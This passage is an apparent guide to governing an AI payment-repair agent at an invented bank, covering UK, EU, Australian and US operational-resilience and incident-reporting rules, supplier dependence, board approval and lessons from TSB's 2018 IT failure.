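An important business service has users outside the firm, and the PRA says that an internal service alone doesn't qualify. Repairing payments is internal, so it isn't one, but sending customers' payments almost certainly is. The PRA expects a firm to look at the whole chain of activities behind such a service. In its example, the risk department's clearance of a trade is part of the chain because the trade can't happen without it. A held payment can't leave until somebody repairs it, so the agent is part of the chain too.

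The bank then has to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs. For held payments, the map shows which failures the clerks could cover:

| What the service needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's model | The agent stops and clerks take over |
| The cloud service that runs the model | The same, and a second supplier's model may stop too |
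| Customers' payment records | Neither the agent nor the clerks can find the right account |
| The payment system | No payment can leave, however many clerks are working |
| Trained clerks | Nobody can take over from the agent |

The PRA expects firms to map these resources whoever supplies them, and to update the map every year or after a significant change. A new model would probably count as one. The bank remains responsible if its supplier fails.

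Firms had to set their tolerances by 31 March 2022 and be able to stay within them in "severe but plausible" scenarios by 31 March 2025, so a bank that launches an agent now gets no grace period. The PRA accepts that rapid technological change may sometimes explain a shortfall, but that would be a weak argument for a bank that chose when to launch its agent.

A bank under both UK regulators needs to consider two tolerances for such a service. The PRA's tolerance is the point at which more disruption would threaten the bank's safety and soundness or, at the largest banks, the country's financial stability. The FCA's tolerance concerns intolerable harm to customers. The invented bank's tolerance of 1,000 delayed payments makes sense as an FCA tolerance, because those payments would be worth about £1.7 million, which wouldn't threaten the bank's survival, but would include wages, rents and house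 deposits. The PRA lets a bank concentrate on the stricter tolerance if it can show that it considered the PRA's aims and that its recovery plans and tests also cover the PRA's tolerance.

### Four days without the agent

The 10,500 payments a month come to about 500 held payments a day. The invented bank has five trained staff who can clear 40 each, at roughly ten minutes a payment. Without the agent they clear 200 a day, and the backlog grows by 300:

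| End of working day | Payments waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,200 |

The backlog passes 1,000 a little over three hours into the fourth day.

The PRA requires every tolerance to include a length of time, so a count of payments alone isn't enough. If the clerks take the oldest payment first, 1,000 waiting payments are the last two working days' arrivals, and the oldest has waited two working days. The bank could therefore write its tolerance as "no more than 1,000 payments waiting, and none for more than two working days", and it would breach both limits at the same moment. In practice the clerks would probably repair wage and house-purchase payments first, which is sensible, but other customers' payments would then pass the two-day limit sooner.

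The tolerance also has to hold at busy times. If 700 payments a day were held in December, the backlog would reach 1,000 by the end of the second day.

With *s* trained staff, the backlog after *d* days is:

d × (500 − 40s)

| Trained staff | Backlog grows each day by | Tolerance breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | On day 4 |
| 8 | 180 | On day 6 |
| 10 | 100 | On day 11 |
| 12 | 20 | On day 51 |
| 13 | It shrinks by 20 | Never |

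Instead of employing 13 repair clerks all year, the bank could train eight people from other teams and call them in. If they arrived at the start of the third day and worked as fast as the clerks, the backlog would peak at 600 and then slowly shrink. People who seldom do the job will be slower, though. If they each repaired 30 payments a day, the backlog would grow by 60 a day after they arrived, and the bank would breach its tolerance on day 9.

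The five clerks could also get slower, since the agent normally does the work. To keep them in practice, the bank could have the agent leave them 25 payments a day to repair. This would take each clerk under an hour and give the bank an up-to-date error rate for manual repairs.

A second model, from a different supplier, could take some of the load. Under the earlier rule that ties the agent's workload to its evidence, a model with 9,000 clean payments in shadow running could release 3,000 a month, or about 143 a day. With five clerks clearing another 200 a day, the backlog would grow by 157 a day and the bank would breach its tolerance on day 7. After 30,000 clean payments, the second model could take over all the smaller payments, and there would be no backlog. A second model wouldn't help if the fault lay in the customers' payment records, because both models read them, but the clerks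 might notice the fault. The bank probably needs both a second model and some reserve staff.

### When the agent runs but gets payments wrong

The PRA expects firms to test for a loss of integrity as well as for outages, and it doesn't count a service as within its tolerance if the service is running but can't be trusted.

Suppose an outdated rule makes the invented agent misdirect every payment it releases alone for a day, sending about 476 payments worth £380,000 to the wrong accounts. Staff have to identify the wrong payments, ask the receiving banks to return the money and repay the customers. If each case takes half an hour, that is 238 hours of work, or nearly seven days for all five clerks. Meanwhile they can't repair held payments, so the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 1,000 at the end of the second day. In an ordinary outage, it wouldn't reach 1,000 until the fourth day.

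The people who trace lost money should not also clear the queue. The bank could use its fraud or complaints staff for the tracing, but only if their managers have agreed beforehand.

The bank should test both kinds of failure. The PRA accepts paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems, provided the test doesn't put the service at risk. It expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often, which will usually include firms with agents. It also wants some tests in which the firm expects to exceed its tolerance, so that the board knows where the limit lies and can explain to supervisors why that is acceptable. Ten working days without the model would be such a test for the invented bank. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June draft that firms add AI failures to their existing cyber and technology exercises.

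### The decision to stop, and to restart

By the third evening, with 900 payments waiting, somebody will suggest switching the agent back on to meet the impact tolerance, although nobody has found the fault. The PRA says a tolerance shouldn't force a firm into inappropriate action, and that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when the firm can't be sure its data is right.

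The bank can make the choice easier by suspending only part of the agent's work. Its five clerks can clear 200 payments a day indefinitely, which is 40% of the total. If the fault affects only some types of repair, and these make up no more than 40% of the work, the bank can give them to the clerks for as long as necessary without building up a backlog.

For a full stop, the bank can settle its decisions in advance:

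| Time since the stop | Payments waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | About 30 | Restart the types of repair that the fault can't affect |
| End of day 1 | 300 | Call in the eight reserve staff unless the bank has found and fixed the cause |
| End of day 2 | 600 | Move work to the second model, if its evidence allows, and warn customers |
| End of day 3 | 900 | If nobody knows the cause, keep the agent off and accept that the tolerance will break |

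After a restart, the agent could clear most of a 900-payment backlog in just over a day by running at its hourly cap. But at that speed, a recently faulty agent could lose the bank £1 million a day instead of £380,000. It would be safer to let the agent handle only new payments while the five clerks clear the backlog, which would take them four and a half days.

### Reporting an incident in the UK

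On 18 March 2027 the UK's three financial authorities will introduce a joint system for reporting operational incidents and important supplier contracts. One reason, given in the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026), is that many of the incidents firms report begin at third parties. The authorities first proposed three separate reports for each incident but, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), merged them into one that the firm updates as it learns more.

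The PRA's supervisory statement on the new rules, *Operational resilience* (2026), defines an operational incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a service to outside users or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of their data. A firm must report to the PRA any incident that could pose a risk to its safety and soundness, to policyholder protection (for insurers) or to financial stability (for the largest firms). The FCA's test includes intolerable harm to consumers.

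One of the PRA's examples is close to an error an agent could make. An analyst uploads the wrong payment file, a later check misses the mistake, and the bank sends incorrect settlement instructions. Money reaches the wrong customers, and reversing the payments by hand causes further delays. The PRA treats all of this as one incident. The invented agent's 476 wrong payments would therefore be one incident, and the bank couldn't avoid reporting it by treating each £800 payment as too small to report.

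A single payment to the wrong J. Smith wouldn't meet either test. The 476 might well meet the FCA's test and probably wouldn't meet the PRA's, but the bank has to use its judgement. The signs the PRA lists include escalation to the board or the senior manager for operations, and a risk that the firm will break an impact tolerance. After a complete stop, the invented bank can work out on the first day that it will break its tolerance on the fourth unless something changes, so it shouldn't wait until the fourth day to consider a report.

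The PRA expects the first information within 24 hours of the firm deciding that an incident meets the threshold, but accepts that a firm may take longer if it needs everyone to work on the incident. The firm then updates the report after any significant change, such as finding the cause or starting its continuity plan. It has 30 working days after resolving the incident to finish the report, or at most 60 if 30 is impracticable.

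The PRA and the FCA seem to differ on near-misses. If the payment system refused 300 attempts by the agent to pay a thief, no customer would lose anything, and the PRA says such an event falls outside the new reports. But the FCA said in October that firms must include significant AI near-misses in their incident reporting. The bank should log near-misses and ask the FCA how to report them. It also still has an older duty to tell the PRA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which could include these attempts.

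The new rules also make firms report their material arrangements with third parties. The contract for the agent's model would probably count as one, because the invented bank breaches a tolerance within four days of losing the model. Smaller firms have less to do. According to *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*, a law firm's note, about 90% of firms regulated only by the FCA fall into a simpler "standard" tier for incident reports.

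A separate UK regime covers the suppliers themselves. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. The regulators' rules, in force since 1 January 2025, require designated suppliers to manage risk, test their resilience and report incidents. The bank should check whether the Treasury has designated its model supplier or the cloud company that supplier relies on. Designation wouldn't remove any of the bank's own duties.

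### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses, and deals with disruption involving information and communication technology (ICT). The invented bank would have to comply if it had, say, a Dublin subsidiary with its own agent. A model that the subsidiary reaches over the internet would probably count as an ICT service.

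DORA requires firms to manage ICT risk, report major incidents, test their systems and control their suppliers, and it makes a firm's directors responsible for this work. Most firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select larger firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled testers imitate real attackers. These tests normally take place every three years. An agent that releases payments belongs in both kinds of test.

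The EU's reporting deadlines are tighter than the UK's. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

If the Dublin subsidiary notices at 10:00 on a Friday that its agent is misdirecting payments and classifies the incident as major at 15:00, its first notice is due by 19:00. If it classified the incident only at 09:00 on Saturday, it would have one hour rather than four, because the notice is also due within 24 hours of discovering the incident. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks may not do so for the first two reports. After the first notice, the bank has 72 hours to send an intermediate report, even if nothing has changed. The final report,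 with the root cause and the losses, is due a month after the latest intermediate one. A bank whose agent runs on Saturdays therefore needs someone on duty who can classify an incident.

Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, the first year of the reporting system. According to the National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*, the main causes were system failures and outside events, including problems at suppliers, and only 10% of the incidents were related to cyber security. (The ESAs are the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities.) A bank with an agent should therefore prepare for a broken update or a supplier's outage at least as carefully as for a cyberattack. Few of these firms probably relied on agents in 2025, so the proportions may change.

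The ESAs' July statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), mainly concerns attackers who use advanced AI. It encourages firms to list their AI components in their inventories, plan for several systems failing together and keep backups away from the risks that threaten the main systems. It also asks supervisors to ensure that each firm's management body is committed to this work, and says firms should review their risk appetite to include thresholds for their own use of advanced AI models. The invented bank could put its acceptance criteria and impact tolerance side by side in its risk appetite statement and note that they measure different things.

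### Australia, the United States and the Basel Committee

Australia's CPS 230 uses much the same ideas as the UK rules under different names. A bank must identify its critical operations, which include payments, and set tolerance levels for each, covering the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it could lose and the minimum service it would maintain. The minimum service level suits an agent well. The invented bank's five clerks provide 40% of normal service, and under CPS 230 the board would have to decide whether that is enough.

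The United States has no equivalent binding rule. In 2020 the banking agencies published a paper of sound practices that encourages the largest banks to set a "tolerance for disruption". A separate rule from 2021 requires banks of all sizes to report serious computer-security incidents, including failed system upgrades that cause widespread outages. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks what limits they put on agents, how they track an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. The agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

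The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in 2021. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, calls them a refinement of the Committee's earlier work on operational risk, outsourcing and business continuity rather than a significant change. The principles aren't binding, but a bank that meets the UK's rules will probably already meet most of them.

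For an incident that affects several countries, the shortest deadline decides how fast the bank has to work:

| Where | First notice to the regulator |
|---|---|
| UK (from 18 March 2027) | Expected within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets the threshold |
| EU | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Australia | Within 24 hours of a critical operation going outside its tolerance; 72 hours for other material incidents |
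| US | Within 36 hours of deciding that the incident is serious enough to report |

### Dependence on a few model suppliers

Banks have less choice of suppliers than their contracts may suggest. Several AI products may run on the same company's model, and several models on the same company's cloud. In October 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours, and in November Microsoft had a 24-hour outage, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

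Outages of this length would have little effect on the hypothetical bank. After a full day without the model, its clerks would have 300 payments waiting. The bank risks exceeding its tolerance only if the model is unavailable for most of a week, which a supplier's decision is more likely to cause than a technical fault.

AI companies have already cut off or limited access to their models. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to some Claude models with less than five days' notice. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model for long tasks from its own staff until it had written new tests. Reuters reports that European banks had only limited access to Anthropic's Mythos this year. The American agencies are also asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed models, and a ban might force banks that do to replace them quickly.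 No bank lost a working agent in any of these cases, so they show how a supplier could withdraw one but not how often that will happen.

Under DORA, the ESAs can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (ESAs, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

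As of 2 December 2026, the list included no company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects one on the list "sooner rather than later". For now, a bank has a supplier under direct oversight if it buys its model through Google Cloud, but not if it buys straight from Anthropic. The advantage is small because the ESAs only began to build AI risks into their examinations this year, and they examine how the supplier manages risk rather than whether a bank's agent works.

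Reuters reported in October that supervisors also require euro zone banks to map how they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, an expensive arrangement in which a completely separate system takes over if the main one is compromised. The invented bank's reserve clerks are a much cheaper form of the same idea, provided they don't need the compromised system to do their work.

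Reserve staff and second models can both fail when many banks need them at once. If one supplier's fault stopped the agents at six banks on the same morning, all six would look for temporary payments staff. A second model might run on the same cloud as the one it replaces. The bank should therefore train its own people and check where each model runs before signing a contract.

### Leaving a supplier

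DORA requires an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, which reproduces the text, lists possible supplier failure among the risks to plan for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) also requires the firm's policy to call for a documented exit plan for each contract, with periodic reviews and tests. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, contracts must also cover incident notices, business continuity, the return of data, termination rights, audits and subcontractors. In the UK, the PRA expects contracts for material outsourcing to require both sides to prepare and test contingency plans.

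These clauses were written for ordinary software, where changing supplier mostly means moving data. The invented bank could move its instructions, test cases and hazard log to a new model in a few days, but not its evidence, because the count of clean payments would start again. Shadow running, the capped pilot and the wider release take eight months in total. If the supplier gave 60 days' notice, the bank would be without a fully tested agent for about six months, and for part of that time it would need nearly all 13 trained staff.

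The bank can shorten the gap by negotiating a longer notice period or by testing the second model while the first is still working. Negotiation may not succeed, because a large AI company has little reason to change its terms for one mid-sized bank. In the test, the second model would propose repairs to the same payments without applying them, and a clerk would look at every case in which the two models disagreed. This comparison would miss errors that both models make, so the clerk should also check a random sample of the cases in which they agree.

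The bank also needs to rehearse the plan. On one quiet day each quarter, it could switch the agent off at opening time, call in the eight reserve staff and measure how fast everyone works. If the 13 people average 30 payments a day instead of 40, they will fall 110 short of the usual 500, and in a real outage the bank would breach its tolerance on the tenth day, even if the reserves worked from the start. A rehearsal would reveal this while the bank can still switch the agent back on.

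## Put the case to the board

The reserve staff, the second model and the quarterly rehearsals all cost money, and the invented bank's head of payment operations has already promised savings from the payment-repair agent. Someone who hasn't made that promise should decide whether the agent goes live. The board should make that decision because the agent sends money without a person approving each payment.

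### What the board decides

Most directors of a large bank are non-executives, who don't work in the business and may meet ten times a year. They can't supervise an agent, but they can set the terms on which the bank uses one. The Financial Stability Board's practices start from the same division of work. The invented bank's board keeps five decisions:

- the bank's risk appetite, including how much of the risk customers may bear;
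- the acceptance criteria for the highest-risk agents, and a total limit for all agents together;
- the impact tolerance for each important business service, which the PRA requires a board to approve;
- the ceiling on autonomy, meaning the highest tier an agent may have without the board's consent;
- whether each of the highest-risk agents may start, and later whether it may do more.

The Chief Risk Officer can propose a limit of 12 wrong releases a year, show what limits of 6 or 15 would mean, and leave the directors to choose. The team that built the agent shouldn't make the proposal, because it would be setting the standard for its own work.

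Committees and named managers decide the rest. The bank divides the work by the autonomy tiers and action classes that already describe the agent's boundary:

| How hard the actions are to undo | A person takes or approves each action (T0 to T2) | The agent acts and a person supervises (T3) | The agent acts alone (T4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: reading, drafting, internal notes (A1 to A5) | Manager of the team that uses it | Head of the business area | Head of the business area, with the risk team's agreement |
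| Harder: closing cases, messages to customers, blocking cards (A6 to A8) | Head of the business area | AI risk committee | AI risk committee |
| Impossible, or able to spread: moving money, regulatory filings, permissions, creating agents (A9 to A12) | AI risk committee | Board's risk committee | Full board |

The AI risk committee consists of executives from risk, technology, legal and the business. Most firms have a similar body. In the survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, 84% of respondents reported a central governance or model-risk forum, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

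The table gives two poor results. The agent's larger payments go to the committee because a person approves each one, although errors in them could cost £24,000 a year, against a limit of £9,600 for the small ones. An agent that only reads data falls in the top row, where the most junior managers decide, even if it can see every customer's records. The bank therefore moves an agent up a level if its expected losses pass a set amount or if it can reach sensitive data on many customers. An agent that works at two tiers goes to the more senior body for both, so the same people see all its risks.

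### Thousands of staff-built agents

Five minutes is too short to judge an agent, but even at that pace, a board that spent an hour on staff-built agents at each of its ten annual meetings would decide only 120 a year. BNY has 20,000 employees building agents, and its board would need about 167 years to decide on one from each of them.

A board can instead approve the platform's limits, including the ceiling on autonomy that Hsu and colleagues want the platform's software to enforce. The invented bank's board might allow staff-built agents up to T2 and make classes A9 to A12 unavailable. Managers then approve individual agents within those limits. If an agent exceeds them, the directors should hear at once rather than in a quarterly report, because the same fault could let every other agent on the platform do so too.

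Few agents should reach the full board for now. In the October survey, 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The largest firms will have more cases to consider, since ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey.

### Who answers for the agent in the UK

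Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, regulators must approve the people who hold a firm's most senior roles. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. The chairs of the board and its main committees need approval too, but most other non-executive directors don't.

One of the regime's conduct rules requires a senior manager to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation (Norton Rose Fulbright, *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case*, 2023). Separately, the Financial Services and Markets Act lets a regulator act against a manager when the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area, but the regulator must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

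The test concerns the manager's conduct, so a payment to the wrong J. Smith doesn't by itself put the invented bank's chief operating officer in breach. She would risk being in breach if she had never read the safety case, or if she had left the agent on after clerks reported a run of errors. She can delegate the daily work to the head of payment operations, but she has to make sure that person is suitable and check how the work is going.

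In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), published by Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, adds that the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effect on retail finance. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) lists accountability among the matters the review leaves for careful analysis, particularly where agents act for firms or consumers.

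The FCA gave its clearest answer in November. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls manage those risks in real time and under stress.

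That settles who is accountable, but not how much testing is enough. The closest thing to a standard is in the FCA's October examples. According to the National Law Review, they treat it as good practice for senior managers to seek the information and expertise they need to understand AI risks in their area. A manager whose agent has a written safety case, with limits set in advance, would probably find it easier to show that they took reasonable steps than one who has only supplier presentations, though no regulator has promised this.

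### Duties on the board itself

Article 5 of DORA, the EU's resilience law, requires a firm's management body, usually its board, to set the firm's tolerance for technology risk, approve the continuity and recovery plans and the policy on outside technology suppliers, and review the audit plans and the budget. Its members must also keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. The directors of the invented bank's Dublin subsidiary could ask specialists to draft all this, but would still have to approve it and answer for it. Some EU countries can penalise directors personally.

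Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board of a listed company should declare in its annual report whether its material controls were effective at the balance-sheet date, and describe any that weren't. This applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, and the first declarations will appear in early 2027. A company may depart from the Code if it explains why.

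Each board chooses which controls are material. If the invented bank were listed, its board would probably include sanctions screening, because a screening failure can lead to a large fine. It might leave out the agent's £25,000 cap, which is tiny beside a bank's profits. The declaration also covers only a single day, so a control that failed in June and worked again by 31 December could count as effective. A director who wants to know whether the agent's limits held all year has to ask for a separate report.

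### TSB, April 2018

TSB's board asked questions, received a great deal of evidence and approved a change that shut customers out of their accounts. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran its systems on a platform belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. It moved most of the bank in one weekend, 20 to 22 April 2018.

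The customer data arrived intact, but up to 1.9 million people couldn't bank online, some for weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress. TSB didn't get back to normal until December.

The board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to review what had happened. The firm's report of November 2019 found that the directors had asked some pertinent questions but missed certain "common sense challenges". TSB had delayed the move by about four months when parts of the work were up to seven months late, and the directors didn't ask why four months would be enough.

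TSB decided on 20 September 2017 to replan, and nine days later, before it had a new plan, it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The board approved the new plan on 24 October. The FCA found that the directors hadn't sufficiently challenged whether that plan was achievable or why the first plan had slipped.

The board also had poor information. More than 2,000 defects were open when the system went live, and the board had heard of about 800. The review called the head of IT's assessment that the bank was ready "ill-judged" (Williams, 2019). Around the end of February 2018, a decision taken outside the proper committee cut back a test of both new data centres running together under load. TSB had weighed the risk of running the full test but not the risk of leaving it out. The FCA thinks the full test would probably have exposed the fault behind much of the online disruption.

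Paul Pester, then chief executive, blamed SABIS for the shortcut and said he and the board would never have gone ahead had they known about it. That is a fair defence on the test, although the FCA treats the decision as TSB's own. It doesn't apply to the timetable, which the directors could see for themselves.

The board disputed parts of the review. TSB (2019) listed nine successful rehearsals and earlier moves, written assurances from executives and suppliers, outside experts who had judged the governance rigorous, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot had about one participant for every 3,250 TSB customers. It was too small to show whether the platform could cope with all of them, and capacity turned out to be one of the faults.

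### A supplier's letter and three fines

Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from four critical subcontractors, all but one of which came with caveats. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, covered the letter in one paragraph of his statement and wrote that he was satisfied with it, but the board never received the letter itself.

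In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total would have been £69.5 million without a discount for settling. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he also settled. It found that he had relied too much on the letter and hadn't had SABIS formally reassessed after problems with earlier, smaller moves. It concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in his position".

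Five years passed between the failure and that fine. A manager at the invented bank may have to explain in 2032 why a step seemed reasonable in 2027, so she has good reason to write down what she asked and what people told her.

The reviewers and regulators had the benefit of hindsight, and the warning signs would have been less obvious at the time. Even so, Bvalco's *Governance lessons to be learned from TSB debacle* draws lessons from the review that take little effort to follow: when the board saw warnings, it should have paused, pressed harder, and considered ways to reduce the risk. A firm deploying an agent would make the same mistake if it announced the savings before shadow running ended.

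### The board paper

The full safety case may run to 80 pages, and the directors should be able to open it. The paper that asks for a decision can be four pages long if it puts the unwelcome facts where nobody can miss them. For the payment-repair agent, with invented results from the first two stages of testing, it might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its boundary, the agent can safely release up to 50 held payments a day, of up to £500 each, for 42 working days |
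| Criteria | At most 1 wrong release in 10,000; a serious fault stops within 15 minutes and costs at most £25,000; no never events |
| Results | Replay: one wrong release in 47,000, at the second attempt. Shadow running: none found in 30,000. No tester got past a limit |
| Weakest evidence | Staff found only 90 of 100 errors planted in the shadow run, so they may have missed real ones |
| Dissent | The fraud investigator wants outsiders to attack the agent before it pays anyone |
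| Fallback | Clerks still repair every other payment and can take back these 50 a day |
| Conditions | What must be true before the start, what would stop the pilot, and when approval ends |

The paper should report the first attempt at replay, because an agent that keeps retaking a test will eventually pass by luck. It should include the supplier's letter in full, with its caveats, and state what happens if the board says no. The law firm Skadden summarises a case from the Financial Stability Board's June draft in which a large bank built a machine-learning model for trading, found that it didn't consistently beat the existing one, and kept the old model. Here, if the board refused, the clerks would carry on and the savings would arrive later or not at all.

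If the planted errors show that staff catch 90% of errors, 30,000 clean payments count as only 27,000. By the rule of three, the error rate could then be as high as 1 in 9,000, or about 13 wrong payments a year at full volume, just over the limit of 12. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support asking the board for full release. At an error rate of 1 in 9,000, a pilot of 2,100 payments would produce about 0.23 wrong payments, or roughly one in every four pilots. If the agent keeps running in shadow on the payments it doesn't release, it could pass the 33,334 clean payments it needs within the first month.

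### Risk, audit and outside assessors

Banks usually arrange their checks in three lines. The business that runs the agent is the first, the risk and compliance teams are the second, and internal audit is the third. In the invented bank, the second line writes its own page of the board paper, and the product team can't edit that page.

The quality of that page depends on the people who write it. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that second-line teams were approaching AI cautiously, partly because they lacked the skills, and that participants disagreed about whether so much caution was right. Several thought validators could no longer rely on understanding how a model works internally and should depend more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. This approach suits the payment-repair agent,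 because a risk officer can check a payment cap without knowing why the model chose a payee.

Internal audit shouldn't approve the agent, since it would later have to examine its own decision. It can check the board paper against the records, for example by counting the open defects in the testing system. If somebody had done that at TSB, the directors would have seen 2,000 defects instead of 800.

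Auditors should also check who signed each statement. Two months before its move, TSB changed its sign-off so that the IT function attested to which of the load and performance tests had been done. The FCA found no sign that anyone had explicitly pointed this out to the board.

Hsu and colleagues recommend an outside assessor for higher-risk agents. The board's risk committee should choose that assessor and receive the report directly. Directors should read the report's scope before its conclusion. Some of TSB's reviews covered only part of the work or described a single moment, and the board doesn't appear to have discussed those limits at some crucial points. A separate panel could consider less technical concerns, such as how errors affect vulnerable customers. The Paypers reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

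### Questions for directors without technical training

UK Finance, the banking trade body, wants AI risk on the agenda of every board and executive committee meeting, and wants directors to question executives about who is responsible for what, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Risk Management Now a Key Priority for UK's Financial Institutions* (2026). A standing item helps only if somebody asks something awkward. These need no knowledge of AI:

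| Question | An answer that should worry a director |
|---|---|
| What is the most this could cost before somebody stops it? | "It wouldn't do that." |
| Which limits would still work if the model did something nobody expected? | "We've instructed it not to." |
| How many faults are open, and who counted them? | "Nothing significant." |
| Which tests did you shorten, move or drop? | "That was a technical decision." |
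| Has the supplier finished this work, or does it expect to? | "They're very confident." |
| Who thinks we should wait, and may I talk to them? | "Everyone is on board." |
| If we switch it off on our busiest day, who does the work? | "We'd switch it back on." |
| Why this date? | "We've announced it." |

A director should ask for evidence even when the answer is good. If the answer is a reassuring "fifteen minutes," for example, the director can ask to watch a drill.

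### A draft decision

The invented bank's board could record its decision like this:

The board's decision of 2 February 2027 approves a pilot of the payment-repair agent from 1 March. Approval ends after 42 working days or on 30 April, whichever comes first, and a suspension does not extend it. The agent may release up to 50 payments a day, of up to £500 each, within its approved boundary, and may not propose larger payments to approvers. The chief operating officer is accountable for the pilot, and the head of payment operations runs it. Before the first payment, the payment system must enforce both limits and the end date, internal audit must have seen it refuse a 51st payment, and the supplier must have confirmed in writing that the model version will stay the same until 30 April. During the pilot, clerks must check every released payment the same day. The first wrong release suspends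 the agent until the Chief Risk Officer agrees to a restart, and the second ends the pilot. A never event also ends the pilot, and the chair must hear of it that day. Staff must stop the agent within 15 minutes in two unannounced drills, and the bank may not reduce the number of repair clerks. A new model, tool or permission ends the approval. Before any request for wider release, an outside team must have tried to make the agent pay a thief, the board's risk committee must have read the team's report, and the agent must have at least 33,334 clean payments in shadow running. The fraud investigator advised the board to complete the outside test and review its report before the pilot, but the board accepted the risk for payments of up to £500 that clerks check daily.

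The conditions have to specify when they apply. TSB judged SABIS ready on supplier procurement, subject to further steps after the move. By then, TSB could no longer go back to the Lloyds platform. The invented bank can go back to using its clerks at any time because they are still there. Its payment system also enforces the pilot's end date, so the agent stops even if everyone forgets about the pilot.

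The fraud investigator's objection is reasonable. A customer could still lose £500 to a thief, and a check that evening wouldn't bring the money back. The board could just as reasonably have waited a month for the outside team. Because the disagreement is recorded, nobody can claim the risk was unforeseeable if a thief succeeds.

The pilot puts £25,000 a day at risk, which is a small sum for a board to consider, and a board that trusted its risk committee could delegate this step. But the pilot leads to an agent that releases £8 million a month. If the directors first see the agent at that stage, the bank may already have moved its clerks to other work and signed a long contract, and refusing will be much harder.

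### Whether boards know enough

One objection is that directors can't judge a safety case for an agent, so their approval adds little. The October survey gives this some support. It found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for systems they had bought, where most relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms. If a firm's own specialists have a limited understanding of a purchased model, its directors won't understand it any better.

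The survey asked firms about their practices but didn't test directors' knowledge, and its findings describe only the firms that took part. The FCA and the Bank of England had 196 respondents and drew most of the detailed findings from the 105 that answered in full.

TSB's record supports the objection only in part. The question about four months and seven months required only simple arithmetic. The missing load test was more technical, but a director could have understood the sentence "we have not tested both data centres together" if the board papers had included it. The directors' lack of expertise seems to have mattered less than what they were told and how hard they pressed for answers.

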